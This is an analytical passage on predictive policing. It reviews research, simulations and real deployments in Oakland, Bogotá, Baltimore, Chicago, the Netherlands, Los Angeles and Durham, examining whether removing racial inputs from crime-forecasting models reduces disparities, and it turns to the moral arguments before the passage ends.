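#### Penalizing the disparity that remains

Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, used the same data but removed racial and ethnic percentages, age percentages, data on immigration and English proficiency, and other columns calculated for particular racial or immigrant groups, leaving 72 predictors. They then trained neural networks to predict violent crime while penalizing any difference in average forecasts between communities with different demographic profiles.

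Their measure of disparity, DPVar, is the variance of the average forecast across these profiles. It is zero if every profile has the same average forecast. In the invented city used earlier to explain feature removal, with race as the only demographic variable and all relationships linear, DPVar would be 0.30 for the model with race, 0.20 for the race-blind model and 0.12 for the model that holds race constant.

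With real data, DPVar is harder to calculate because almost no two communities have the same ten demographic percentages. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network to estimate the average forecast for any demographic profile, and updated it each time the crime model changed. The penalty pushes the crime model towards forecasts that the second network cannot predict from demographics. The crime model never receives the demographic data, so forecasting would not require them.

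Deleting the columns did not eliminate the disparity, and reducing it further made the forecasts less accurate. Petrulionyte and colleagues compared several kinds of penalty over five random divisions of the data. Their own two methods and one older method had the lowest errors over most of the range. Another penalty, which targets only linear relationships between demographics and forecasts, achieved the lowest disparity but reduced accuracy much more. When the researchers allowed more disparity, all the methods had similar errors.

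This loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to race alone. The ten percentages also cover age, immigration and English proficiency, so the penalty also discourages predictions of more crime in communities with more young adults. Someone who objects to racial disparities in forecasts might not object to disparities by age. As with Wilkinson and Čevora, there is no model with the racial columns for comparison, so the results show how much accuracy is lost by removing the remaining disparity, but not how much was lost by deleting the columns.

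### Earlier experiments on people

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2017) had already reported much the same pattern in models that score individuals. In its data on released prisoners, race added little accuracy to predictions of rearrest, and the other inputs could predict race.

Johndrow and Lum (2019), in *An Algorithm for Removing Sensitive Information*, showed that omitting race from a crime-prediction model left racial disparities in its predictions. They then adjusted the remaining inputs to remove their statistical relationship with race, which eliminated the disparities with little loss of accuracy.

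Wilkinson and Čevora trained a model on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, without using race as an input, and compared the average predicted risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the average was 0.37 for Black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants. Among those who did, it was 0.46 and 0.33, respectively. Applying Rosa nearly eliminated both gaps, and the share of correct predictions fell from 67% to 63%.

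These results support the general point about proxies, but the effects may differ in size for models of neighbourhoods. Data on individuals can include people who are equally poor but of different races, whereas a city like Chicago has almost no equally poor neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. Income, renting and family structure usually predict a neighbourhood's racial make-up better than they predict one person's race. Removing race may therefore reduce accuracy even less in a neighbourhood model than in a model of individuals, and leave even more of the racial pattern in place.

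## Simulations of patrols guided by race-blind models

Removing racial inputs from a model can leave much of the racial pattern in its forecasts. Patrols guided by those forecasts may also change the crime records used to make the next ones. Researchers have simulated this process for several cities to see whether race-blind models would still lead to racially unequal patrols.

PredPol is a race-blind model that uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. The company that sold it said leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other systems, The Markup (2021) reported.

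### Drug crime in Oakland

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) tested a public version of PredPol's algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports that they used police records from 2010 to forecast where drug crime would occur in 2011. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, which police were already patrolling.

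To check whether drug use was really concentrated there, Lum and Isaac used survey data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues later reused some of the figures in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, while another area, picked at random, had seven. The first area had 87 times as many records, but its estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high.

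The estimates depend on where drug users live, which may not be where they buy or use drugs. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends them by arguing that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The estimates would have to be very wrong to explain a gap this large. This part of the result is label bias, because the model was trained on police records, which reflected where police had been looking.

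Lum and Isaac also simulated police finding additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm then recommended those places even more. HRDAG argues that this would happen even if the original records were perfectly representative. A 2022 simulation described by Semsar and colleagues supports the argument. PredPol's algorithm produced hot spots from crimes scattered at random, but only when patrols affected the records.

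### How patrols and records reinforce each other

Ensign and colleagues analyzed this feedback loop mathematically for one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random in proportion to past records, and adds any crimes she finds there to the records. Nobody records the crimes in the other area that day.

In one of Ensign and colleagues' Oakland examples, the two areas start with 609 and 379 records, so the first gets 61.6% of the patrols. The first area has an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day and the second has 2.82, so the first would get 57% of the patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime. On an average day, the officer adds 0.616 × 3.69 = 2.27 records for the first area and 0.384 × 2.82 = 1.08 for the second. The first area therefore accounts for 68% of the new records, which raises its share of later patrols. If 1% of the old records drop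 out each day, as Ensign and colleagues assume, the first area gets roughly 76% of the patrols after a year and 95% after three.

The loop in effect counts the difference in crime twice, once in choosing where to patrol and again in what the patrols find. Even if the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, she eventually spends all her time in the second. If the chances are equal, the loop favors neither area, but it also doesn't correct an imbalance in the old records. With as many records as in the Oakland example, the split would probably stay close to where it started.

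Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no racial data. If police visit one area 90% of the time and another 10%, the department discards the records of 90% of the crimes that patrols find in the first area and 10% of those in the second. The remaining records then reflect how much crime each area has. In simulations, this moved PredPol's forecasts towards the true split of crime between the areas, although they remained noisy. To use the remedy, a department must know which records came from patrols. The remedy also works only if patrols find crime in proportion to how much there is, which they won't if officers are more suspicious of people in one area.

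### Crimes that victims report

PredPol's makers replied that their system uses neither arrests nor drug offences. The makers of HunchLab, a rival system, said theirs relied on crimes reported by victims. A burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so these records depend less on where police go. The patrols are also meant to deter crime rather than to find it, and in a Pittsburgh trial, 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests.

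In Ensign and colleagues' formula, reports from victims weaken the loop. If reported crimes and crimes found by patrols count equally, the first Oakland area ends up with 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 57%. If only reported crimes count, it gets exactly 57%. Both results assume that victims in the two areas report the same share of crimes.

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested what happens when that assumption fails. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, in which the share of victims who had reported the crime to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. They simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported crimes and trained a model similar to PredPol on the rest. Each day the model selected 50 one-kilometre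 squares as hot spots.

In Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victimization and the lowest rate of reporting, the model found only 20% as many hot spots as it should have. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, it found 126% as many as it should have. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. The simulated patrols had no effect on crime or on the records, so these errors did not come from a feedback loop. A simple moving average of past crime produced similar errors.

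Akpinar and colleagues then divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares. Correcting the individual squares would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests comparing an area's crime records with those of similar areas, without using demographic data. This could identify places with unusual reporting patterns, but it could not measure how much crime is missing from their records.

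The Bogotá study did not examine race, so it does not show which racial group would get too many patrols in an American city. One US study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both the victim and the offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. A model trained on victims' reports would send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods if that pattern held across a city, but too few if distrust of the police made residents of those neighbourhoods less willing to report crime.

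### Three models in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, starting in January 2019, using the city's real crime records. They compared PredPol's algorithm with kernel density estimation (KDE), a common way of drawing hot-spot maps that puts a smooth bump at the site of each past crime and adds the bumps together. One version used the previous month's crimes, and another used a longer history that began with a full year. None of the models used race as an input. The researchers used racial data only to compare the patrols in Black and White neighbourhoods.

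Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the neighbourhood, so two officers together would detect 75% of crimes. In half the scenarios, the models learned only from detected crimes. In the other half, they also learned from a random 40% of all crimes, representing reports from the public. The researchers also varied the number of officers (40 or 400) and the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), making eight scenarios. The table shows how often each model did best or worst.

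| Measure | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal police presence in Black and White neighbourhoods | PredPol, 5 of 8 | Long-history KDE, 6 of 8 |
| Equal police presence relative to crime in Black and White neighbourhoods | PredPol, 6 of 8 | Long-history KDE, 7 of 8 |
| Even spread of police across all neighbourhoods | PredPol, 6 of 8 | One-month KDE, 8 of 8 |
| Even spread relative to crime across all neighbourhoods | PredPol, 6 of 8 | One-month KDE, 8 of 8 |
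| Share of crimes detected | PredPol, 7 of 8 | One-month KDE, 6 of 8 |

PredPol did best on every measure, but its patrols became less evenly spread over time in all eight scenarios, compared with only three for the long-history KDE. By the last day, the long-history KDE was detecting the most crime in six scenarios. A department that tested the models for only a few months might therefore choose one that would do worse later.

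The direction of the racial bias depended on the type of crime. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. Sometimes a racial gap narrowed only because police moved from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's. Semsar and colleagues suspect that a longer simulation would have shown the gap widening again in the opposite direction.

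The simulation used the same 40% reporting rate in every neighbourhood, so it leaves out the differences in reporting that distorted the Bogotá forecasts. The researchers also treated the police database as a complete record of crime. If police had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods, the extra patrols there would appear justified in the simulation. The results are therefore better evidence of how bias grows than of how much bias the records contained at the start.

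### Deleting records in Chicago

Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026), in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, deleted crime records from selected parts of Chicago to see how crime forecasts would change. They used HAGEN, a neural network that predicts whether each of eight types of crime will occur in each of the city's 77 community areas. They trained and tuned it on records from January 2022 to August 2024 and tested it on the last four months of 2024.

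In one set of experiments, they deleted half or all of the records from areas where most residents were Black, Hispanic, White or Asian, one group at a time. In another, they deleted between 25% and 100% of the records from the nine least diverse areas. They picked the records at random within the chosen areas.

They counted a forecast of a crime that the police did not record as potential over-policing, and a failure to forecast a recorded crime as potential under-policing. For each error, they added the number of residents from each ethnic group in the area to that group's total. If the model wrongly predicted a robbery in an area with 8,000 Black and 2,000 White residents, for example, they added 8,000 to the Black total for over-policing and 2,000 to the White total. They then calculated each group's share of the citywide total. They used the racial data to decide where to delete records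 and to audit the errors, but trained the model on the crime records.

Deleting records from areas where one group was the majority generally lowered that group's share of predicted over-policing and raised its share of predicted under-policing. But deletions in the only Asian-majority area changed little. For six of the eight crime types, the shifts for Black residents were largest when the deleted records came from Black-majority areas. Deletions in the least diverse areas also shifted errors for Black residents from over-policing to under-policing, probably because most of those areas have Black majorities.

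The Oakland and Chicago models produced opposite errors, both without racial inputs, because their crime records were skewed in opposite directions. Oakland's police had recorded far more drug crime in some neighbourhoods than the survey estimates could explain, so the algorithm sent too many patrols there. In the Chicago experiment, missing records made Black areas look safer than they were, so residents might have received too little protection.

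The shares make the Chicago results look more varied than they are. Since the groups' shares add up to 100%, a fall in Black residents' share means a rise in at least one other group's, even if the number of errors in that group's neighbourhoods stays the same. For battery, deleting records from Hispanic-majority or White-majority areas caused large shifts for groups that were not the majority there.

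Jiang and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test rather than an estimate of real disparities, because real crime records do not go missing at random. The forecasts are also too coarse to direct a patrol. A community area has about 36,000 residents on average, so an officer given a correct prediction that at least one theft will occur there would still not know which street to visit.

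### What the simulations cannot show

None of these simulations compared a model with racial inputs to the same model without them. They show that race-blind models can produce unequal patrols, but not whether adding race would make the patrols more or less equal. In Oakland, for instance, adding the percentage of residents who are Black might have increased the disparity if it helped the model predict recorded drug arrests.

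The results also depend on assumptions about what police do when they arrive. In the Baltimore simulation, officers detect crime but never deter it. If patrols deterred enough crime, recorded crime in the patrolled areas would fall and the model would send police elsewhere, which could weaken or even reverse the feedback loop. Officers might also ignore the forecasts, or be more suspicious of people in areas the software has marked as dangerous. To find out how many people police stop or arrest, researchers need data from real patrols, such as the arrests recorded in a field trial in Los Angeles.

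### Adjusting the forecasts

Instead of deleting inputs, Mohler and colleagues changed how their Indianapolis model learned. An ordinary version of the model chooses the settings that best fit past crime. Their version instead maximizes

fit to past crime − penalty weight × sum of squared differences in patrol per resident between groups.

A larger penalty weight trades more accuracy for smaller differences. This model uses racial population counts, so it is not race-blind, and the penalty changes how heavily the model weights those counts.

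The penalty made patrols per resident nearly equal across groups for robbery and vehicle theft. For assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more patrols than white residents. The ordinary model scored 30% to 250% higher than the penalized model on an index of how much crime occurred in the patrolled squares relative to their area. At worst, the penalized model captured less than a third as much recorded crime as the ordinary one, but it still did at least six times as well as choosing squares at random. Mohler and another of the researchers co-founded PredPol, so they had a commercial interest in showing that such software could be made fairer.

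Arellano, Chen and colleagues (2025), a group of University of Maryland undergraduates, reported a more encouraging result in *Cleansing Data and Bias within Predictive Policing Algorithms*. They found that their model, which took demographic fairness into account, was both fairer and more accurate than PredPol. But the model also used newer machine-learning methods, which may have improved accuracy by more than the fairness adjustment reduced it. The comparison with PredPol therefore does not rule out a loss of accuracy from the adjustment.

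Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, tried to correct the records instead. One part of their neural network uses past crimes and people's movements to estimate how many crimes occur in a census tract. Another part estimates what share of those crimes enters police records, using poverty and unemployment for property crime and a longer list of non-racial census features for violent crime. During training, the network multiplies the two estimates and compares the result with recorded crime. For forecasting, it uses only the first estimate.

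They tested this correction on 2020 data from four cities, along with a penalty that pushes the model to predict equal crime per resident for white and minority groups. The table gives F1 scores for next-day forecasts. F1 combines the share of flagged tracts that had a recorded crime with the share of tracts with a recorded crime that the model flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

| City and crime type | Ordinary model | With fairness penalty | With reporting correction |
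|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, property | 0.405 | 0.403 | 0.386 |
| Minneapolis, property | 0.543 | 0.538 | 0.444 |
| Austin, property | 0.576 | 0.575 | 0.559 |
| Chicago, property | 0.362 | 0.315 | 0.362 |
| Baltimore, violent | 0.410 | 0.372 | 0.366 |
| Minneapolis, violent | 0.331 | 0.213 | 0.287 |
| Austin, violent | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.151 |
| Chicago, violent | 0.286 | 0.199 | 0.215 |

Wu and Frias-Martinez compared three minority groups with white residents on four measures of fairness in each city. The reporting correction reduced the disparity by more than 5% in 69% of these comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime. The penalty did so in 58% and 71%, respectively. For violent crime, however, the penalty more often produced the larger reduction, and it lowered accuracy more in every city except Baltimore.

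Wu and Frias-Martinez found that predicted hot spots tended to contain fewer minority residents after the reporting correction. This improvement is hard to explain. If victims in poor tracts report fewer crimes, the correction should raise the forecasts there, and many of those tracts probably have large minority populations.

The model may not have separated reporting rates from crime rates correctly. Ten recorded burglaries could mean 20 burglaries of which victims reported half, or 40 of which they reported a quarter. Police records alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the network's estimates depend on its built-in assumptions, one of which is that poverty affects reporting but has no direct effect on crime. If poverty does raise crime directly, the network could treat the additional crime as better reporting and forecast too little crime in poor tracts. The lower F1 scores do not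 show whether the model separated the two correctly, because even a perfect correction for underreporting could make it worse at predicting recorded crime.

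## Police systems that dropped or never used racial data

The Dutch national police twice removed data about residents from a crime-prediction system in use nationwide. By 2017 they had dropped a count of "non-Western" residents, and after 2022 they also stopped using neighbourhood statistics on income, age and households. Comparing real forecasts before and after either change could have shown the effect of removing the data, but the police do not appear to have published such a comparison.

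### The Dutch Crime Anticipation System

The Dutch police developed the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) themselves. They used it from October 2015 to December 2025, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The system divided each local team's area into squares 125 metres on a side and estimated the risk of a chosen type of crime in each. *The Datafication of Race-Ethnicity* (van Schie, 2022) reports that the developers started with 1,000-metre squares and kept halving the sides. They found that larger squares were impractical to patrol and that smaller ones would too rarely contain a crime.

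CAS coloured only the 3% of squares with the highest risk, because a team could not cover many more. A specialist in the team then compared the map with other police information and recommended where to patrol. The specialists could not see which inputs had raised a square's risk. The police hoped this would make the specialists look for causes with an open mind, but van Schie warns that staff who are short of time may simply accept the map. Without seeing the inputs, the specialists also could not tell whether a forecast depended more on who lived in an area than on what had happened there.

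At least 110 of the 167 local teams were using CAS by the end of 2017. By late 2022, 160 teams used it for thefts and burglaries from homes and 71 for nuisance by young people, according to the justice minister's answers to written questions in the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2022).

#### The count of "non-Western" residents

Dutch official statistics classify people by origin rather than race. The 2015 version of CAS included the number of "non-Western" residents in each postcode area. This category broadly meant people with family origins in Turkey, Africa, Latin America or most of Asia. CAS did not include counts of residents with Western foreign origins or of native Dutch residents.

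The police removed the count in 2017 at the latest, and possibly in 2016. Van Schie's list of inputs puts the removal before 2017, but the accompanying text puts it in 2017. Dick Willems, the police data scientist who created CAS, supplied details of the inputs in 2017, and that year's version no longer included the count.

According to van Schie, the police gave no official reason. Willems said in an interview for van Woerden's 2018 master's thesis that the police left out ethnic variables to avoid even the appearance of ethnic profiling. This cannot be true of the 2015 version, but it may explain the later change.

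Van Schie suggests two other explanations. Origin may not have predicted crime, as a 2014 study of Rotterdam teenagers found once it took their neighbourhoods into account. Or the other inputs may already have carried the count's information. In both cases, accuracy would have stayed much the same. Retraining the model could have helped to distinguish the two explanations, because the weights on inputs such as income would have shifted only if the count had a weight of its own.

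Nobody outside the police can check this. An evaluation published in 2017 found no convincing proof that CAS was accurate or made police work more efficient. In 2022, van Schie knew of no new tests since the national launch in spring 2017.

In November 2022 the minister told parliament that CAS did not use the percentage of non-Western residents. Until recently, the police had received that figure from the national statistics office as part of a larger dataset, but they now blocked it on arrival. The answer was accurate about CAS at the time, but it left out that an earlier version had used the number of non-Western residents.

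#### The inputs that stayed

The 2017 version still used many statistics that could act as proxies for origin, including the number of one-parent households and people on benefits, average property value and income. It also used the distance to the home of the nearest known offender and the number of known offenders living within 500 and 1,000 metres. The police had relabelled these people "suspects" without changing the definition.

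The neighbourhood statistics were used until the end of 2022, according to a later minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026). The table shows how the inputs changed.

| Input | 2015 version | 2017 to 2022 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of "non-Western" residents | Yes | No | No |
| Neighbourhood income, age and households | Yes, in less detail | Yes | No |
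| Past incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known offenders or suspects living nearby | Yes, in less detail | Yes | Yes |

The count of nearby suspects, which stayed in the model to the end, may have been the best remaining proxy for origin. Van Woerden cites research from 2015 in which people with a non-Western background were crime suspects about four times as often as people without one. A model that counts the suspects living near a square therefore uses information correlated with origin, whether the difference reflects offending, policing or both.

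To limit feedback loops, the police drew past incidents mainly from citizens' reports rather than from officers' own observations. The suspect count could still create such loops, because whom the police identify as a suspect depends partly on where they look. Citizens' reports can also be biased, especially those about nuisance by young people, where a caller's prejudice may determine whether a group on a corner is reported as an incident. The minister conceded in 2022 that reports might contain bias, and that leaving out data on origin made indirect discrimination less likely but did not rule it out.

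The Netherlands Court of Audit had raised a related concern earlier that year. It accepted that the police used no variables that encouraged discrimination, but found that they did too little to check the model for bias, as the minister's June answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022) acknowledge. Removing the origin count could not address this criticism, because an auditor would need data on origin to compare the forecasts for neighbourhoods with different populations. The police blocked those data on arrival, which kept CAS from using them but meant that an auditor would have to get them from the statistics office.

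#### Why the police stopped using CAS

The police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025, after an internal evaluation. The minister told parliament in March 2026 that CAS no longer met current standards and that fixing its shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. The minister added that CAS had helped some teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. The journalists Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) wrote in *Politie-algoritme 'voorspelde' jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* that the algorithm had "predicted" crime for years without proof that it worked.

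Discrimination was not among the stated reasons. The minister said the police had received no indication that CAS discriminated, although Amnesty International had warned that it could reinforce existing prejudices. The lack of any indication is weak reassurance, because van Schie found that the police had not systematically collected data on ethnic profiling. When asked whether CAS had led to more surveillance of neighbourhoods with many residents from migrant families, the minister replied that it might have led to more intensive surveillance in some neighbourhoods.

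### A violence score that used ethnic origin

The Dutch police also removed ethnic origin from RTI-G, a tool that estimated which people were likely to become violent. Until mid-2017, it gave people of Antillean, Moroccan or Somali background a higher score, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*. Officers could arrest and body-search people more often if the police had selected them with the tool, and could confiscate their money and expensive belongings, according to DutchNews' *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023).

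Ethnicity affected people much more directly here than in CAS. Two men with identical police records could get different scores because one had a Moroccan background, whereas the CAS count raised or lowered the forecast for a whole area. Reinder Doeleman, a police information official, told van Woerden that a wrong CAS forecast only sent a patrol to a place where nothing happened. Doeleman overlooked the residents whom officers might stop on such a patrol, but CAS did not put anyone on a list.

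The police withdrew RTI-G in August 2023, days after the news site Follow the Money published an investigation of it. NL Times (2023) reported that they had planned to re-examine the validity of the tool, which dated from 2014, but dropped the plan because they doubted it was useful. They had used it for six years without ethnic origin as an input and had never evaluated whether it was effective.

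### PredPol's predictions by neighbourhood

Unlike CAS, which dropped its racial input, PredPol never had one. Its record in use shows what can happen when a model uses no census data.

Reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo found more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions, from 2018 to 2021, on an unsecured server. They compared the predictions with census data for 38 places that used the software. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and that many went years without one. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median area or none at all. Most Black residents lived in such areas in only four places, and most Latino residents in seven.

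These figures show a racial pattern in the predictions but don't show whether the predictions were inaccurate. If Black and Latino residents were victims of burglary and robbery more often, an accurate model would predict more crime where they lived. Willems made a similar argument about patrols in deprived parts of Dutch cities, telling van Woerden that it would be worse to stay away because "the people who live there have the right to police protection too".

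Differences in how often victims report crimes complicate this defence. Victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in the United States in 2022, according to government figures in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023). An earlier government report found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report crimes than white and better-off victims. PredPol's data would therefore tend to overstate the difference in victimization between these groups' neighbourhoods.

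Even a small difference in reporting can have a large effect when software marks only the places with the highest risk. Suppose every square in two neighbourhoods has 20 burglaries a year, but victims report 60% of them in the first neighbourhood and 50% in the second. The police record 12 burglaries per square in the first and 10 in the second. If the first neighbourhood has enough squares, software that picks the squares with the most recorded burglaries would send every patrol there, even though burglary is equally common in both. Real neighbourhoods are less uniform, but this helps explain how some areas can have crime and still go years without a prediction.

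#### From predictions to patrols

Police do not always follow the predictions. The Markup asked the 38 departments for data on where their officers had patrolled, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a day's worth. Its officers reported visiting 129 of the 23,760 places the software had marked. The racial pattern of the predictions is therefore weak evidence of where Plainfield's officers went.

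Fewer than 100 of the Plainfield predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. Police made so few visits that deterrence cannot explain many of the misses. But even a good model would usually be wrong, because any one type of crime is rare in a small square during a single shift. A fair test would compare the software's success rate with that of squares chosen at random or by an experienced analyst.

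### The Los Angeles trial

A randomized trial in Los Angeles, which compared a predictive policing algorithm with experienced analysts, provides the most direct evidence on whether such software changes whom police arrest. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports the arrest results. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a financial interest in the findings.

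The trial took place in three divisions of the city's police department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, the researchers randomly gave officers in each division a map made by either the algorithm or the department's own crime analysts. Both kinds of map marked small squares where the risk of burglary, car theft or theft from cars was high, and officers did not know which kind they had.

The share of arrests in each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm and days when they relied on analysts. Total arrests in a division were lower or about the same on algorithm days. Police made more arrests inside the squares the algorithm chose than inside those the analysts chose, but the algorithm's squares also had more crime. After the researchers adjusted for this, arrests there were lower or unchanged.

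The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more unequal than the analysts' maps did. It cannot show that either method was fair, because both relied on police records. If both sent officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods too often, each racial group's share of arrests could be the same on days using the algorithm and days using the analysts' maps, and still be biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether arrests were biased in general.

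The trial could also have missed a moderate change. For example, if police made 100 arrests under each method and the algorithm raised the true Black share of arrests from 30% to 40%, the trial would detect the change only about a third of the time by the usual standard of statistical significance. These numbers are invented, but arrests inside a few small squares are rare, so any analysis limited to them is likely to have the same problem.

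A feedback loop would have been even harder to detect. The methods alternated from day to day, so crimes recorded on an analyst's day could influence the algorithm's later maps, and vice versa. Any gradual distortion of the records would have affected both methods. The researchers counted arrests, so they could not tell whether officers had stopped or searched more people without arresting them. Neither method was tested with racial data, so the trial cannot show what adding or removing such data would do.

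### Postcodes and consumer profiles in Durham

Police in Durham, England, used a model that left out ethnicity but included a consumer classification with an explicitly ethnic category. Their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) scored people in custody rather than places. It predicted whether each person would commit a serious offence, only a less serious one, or none in the next two years. Officers used the prediction to help decide who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution.

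HART combined 509 decision trees and used 34 inputs, most of them about a person's criminal history. The others included age, sex, parts of the postcode and a code from Mosaic, a system that the credit-reference company Experian sells to marketers. Mosaic sorts households into types according to where people live and how they are likely to spend money. In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch drew attention to HART's use of Mosaic and pointed out that one type was called "Asian Heritage".

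A developer who looked only for a column labelled "ethnicity" would have judged HART race-blind. The Mosaic code may have been an inaccurate guide to a person's ethnicity, but it could still have let the trees treat people from many Asian households differently. The code's presence among the inputs does not show whether the trees did so, or how much it affected the forecasts.

The postcode is a less clear-cut case. It might predict reoffending because of local poverty or a lack of drug treatment, or because police patrol some areas more heavily and catch more of the people who reoffend there. In a 2018 article, Oswald, Grace and colleagues, some of whom were involved in developing HART, argued that the postcode did not determine anyone's score on its own, because the trees combined it with all the other inputs. That is true of every input in such a model, and proxies often work in combination.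 Oswald and colleagues also recognized that more policing of high-risk postcodes could lead to more arrests there, which would appear to confirm the forecasts, and they considered dropping one of the two postcode inputs.

Durham police have since stopped using HART. They do not appear to have published a comparison of scores with and without the postcode or the Mosaic code, so we do not know how many people's scores would have differed.

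### Prediction systems in 2026

Place-based prediction has outlasted several of its best-known products. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which makes ResourceRouter, took over parts of the business. Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used predictive systems, most of them to forecast where crime would occur.

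In August 2025 the British government announced a programme to build a larger system, an interactive map that would predict where crime was likely across England and Wales. It offered an initial £4 million, asked for prototypes by April 2026 and aimed to have the map working by 2030. The map would use data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders.

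The announcement did not list ethnicity as an input, but that is weak evidence of how the map will treat different neighbourhoods. Records of known offenders raise the same problem as the count of suspects in CAS. Data from councils and social services could help identify people at risk of violence, but they mostly cover people who need public help, so they could act as proxies for poverty and ethnicity. The government did not say how much weight each source would have or whether developers would have to test the map without some of them.

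Publishing a system's inputs helps, but it is not enough to settle whether the system is accurate or fair. The Dutch Algorithm Register clearly describes the data CAS used in its final years and records that the police carried out a human rights impact assessment. The entry does not give the system's accuracy or the ethnic make-up of the neighbourhoods it marked.

When police remove an input from a model, they could often compare the old and new versions with little extra work, because they already have both models and the records needed to run them on the same weeks. Had the Dutch police done this in 2017, they could have reported how many of the coloured squares changed and whether the new ones contained more or fewer recorded burglaries. A second comparison after 2022 would have shown whether the model still coloured the same squares using the remaining neighbourhood statistics.

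## Moral and legal arguments over racial inputs

A police department could compare forecasts with and without a racial input to learn how many patrols the input moves and how much accuracy it adds. It would still have to decide whether using the input is right and whether it is lawful. The moral arguments depend heavily on how patrols affect the people living in the areas they are sent to. Much of the legal uncertainty is about whether using a neighbourhood's racial make-up counts as using any individual's race.

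### The case for keeping race in the model

The main argument for racial inputs is about protecting victims. It has three premises.

1. Police prevent some crime by patrolling the places where it is most likely to happen.
2. Racial inputs help a model to find those places.
3. Residents of minority neighbourhoods suffer more crime than other people, so they lose most when forecasts get worse.

If all three are true, a department that deletes the inputs is harming minority victims to protect its reputation. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy made the underlying moral point in *Race, Crime, and the Law* (1997), arguing that American police and courts had wronged Black people by failing to protect them from crime, as well as by mistreating Black suspects.

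There is good evidence that patrols prevent crime. A 2018 National Academies review, which Einarsson and colleagues quote, found that concentrating police on hot spots reduces crime in the short term without simply pushing it into the surrounding streets. The evidence on software-guided patrols is more mixed, as some studies find an extra reduction and others find none.

The claim that race improves the forecasts is weaker. Race can add little when a model already uses detailed local data and has learned each tract's usual level of crime, as in the New York test on the following year. Some of the improvement may also be in predicting police records rather than crime itself. Victims therefore probably lose little protection when a department removes race from its model, at least where the department has good crime records.

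Even where including race improves forecasts, the benefits and burdens may fall on different people, and better forecasts do not settle how to weigh one against the other. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jabri, which found that patrol software reduced serious property and violent crime but also had racially disproportionate effects on arrests, including arrests for minor offences. A pensioner may be spared a burglary while a teenager on the same street is arrested for something police would have ignored elsewhere.

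Another argument for including race is that leaving it out can make a model's errors worse in minority areas. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Yang and Dobbie quote, warned in 2017 that banning such variables in hiring models could increase discrimination. Suppose each vacant house is associated with four extra burglaries a year in mostly white tracts and two in mostly Black ones, and the tracts are otherwise alike. A race-blind model trained on equal numbers of both kinds of tract would add about three burglaries per vacant house. It would predict too many burglaries in Black tracts with many vacant houses, and police following it would send unnecessary patrols there. A model that included race could learn both figures.

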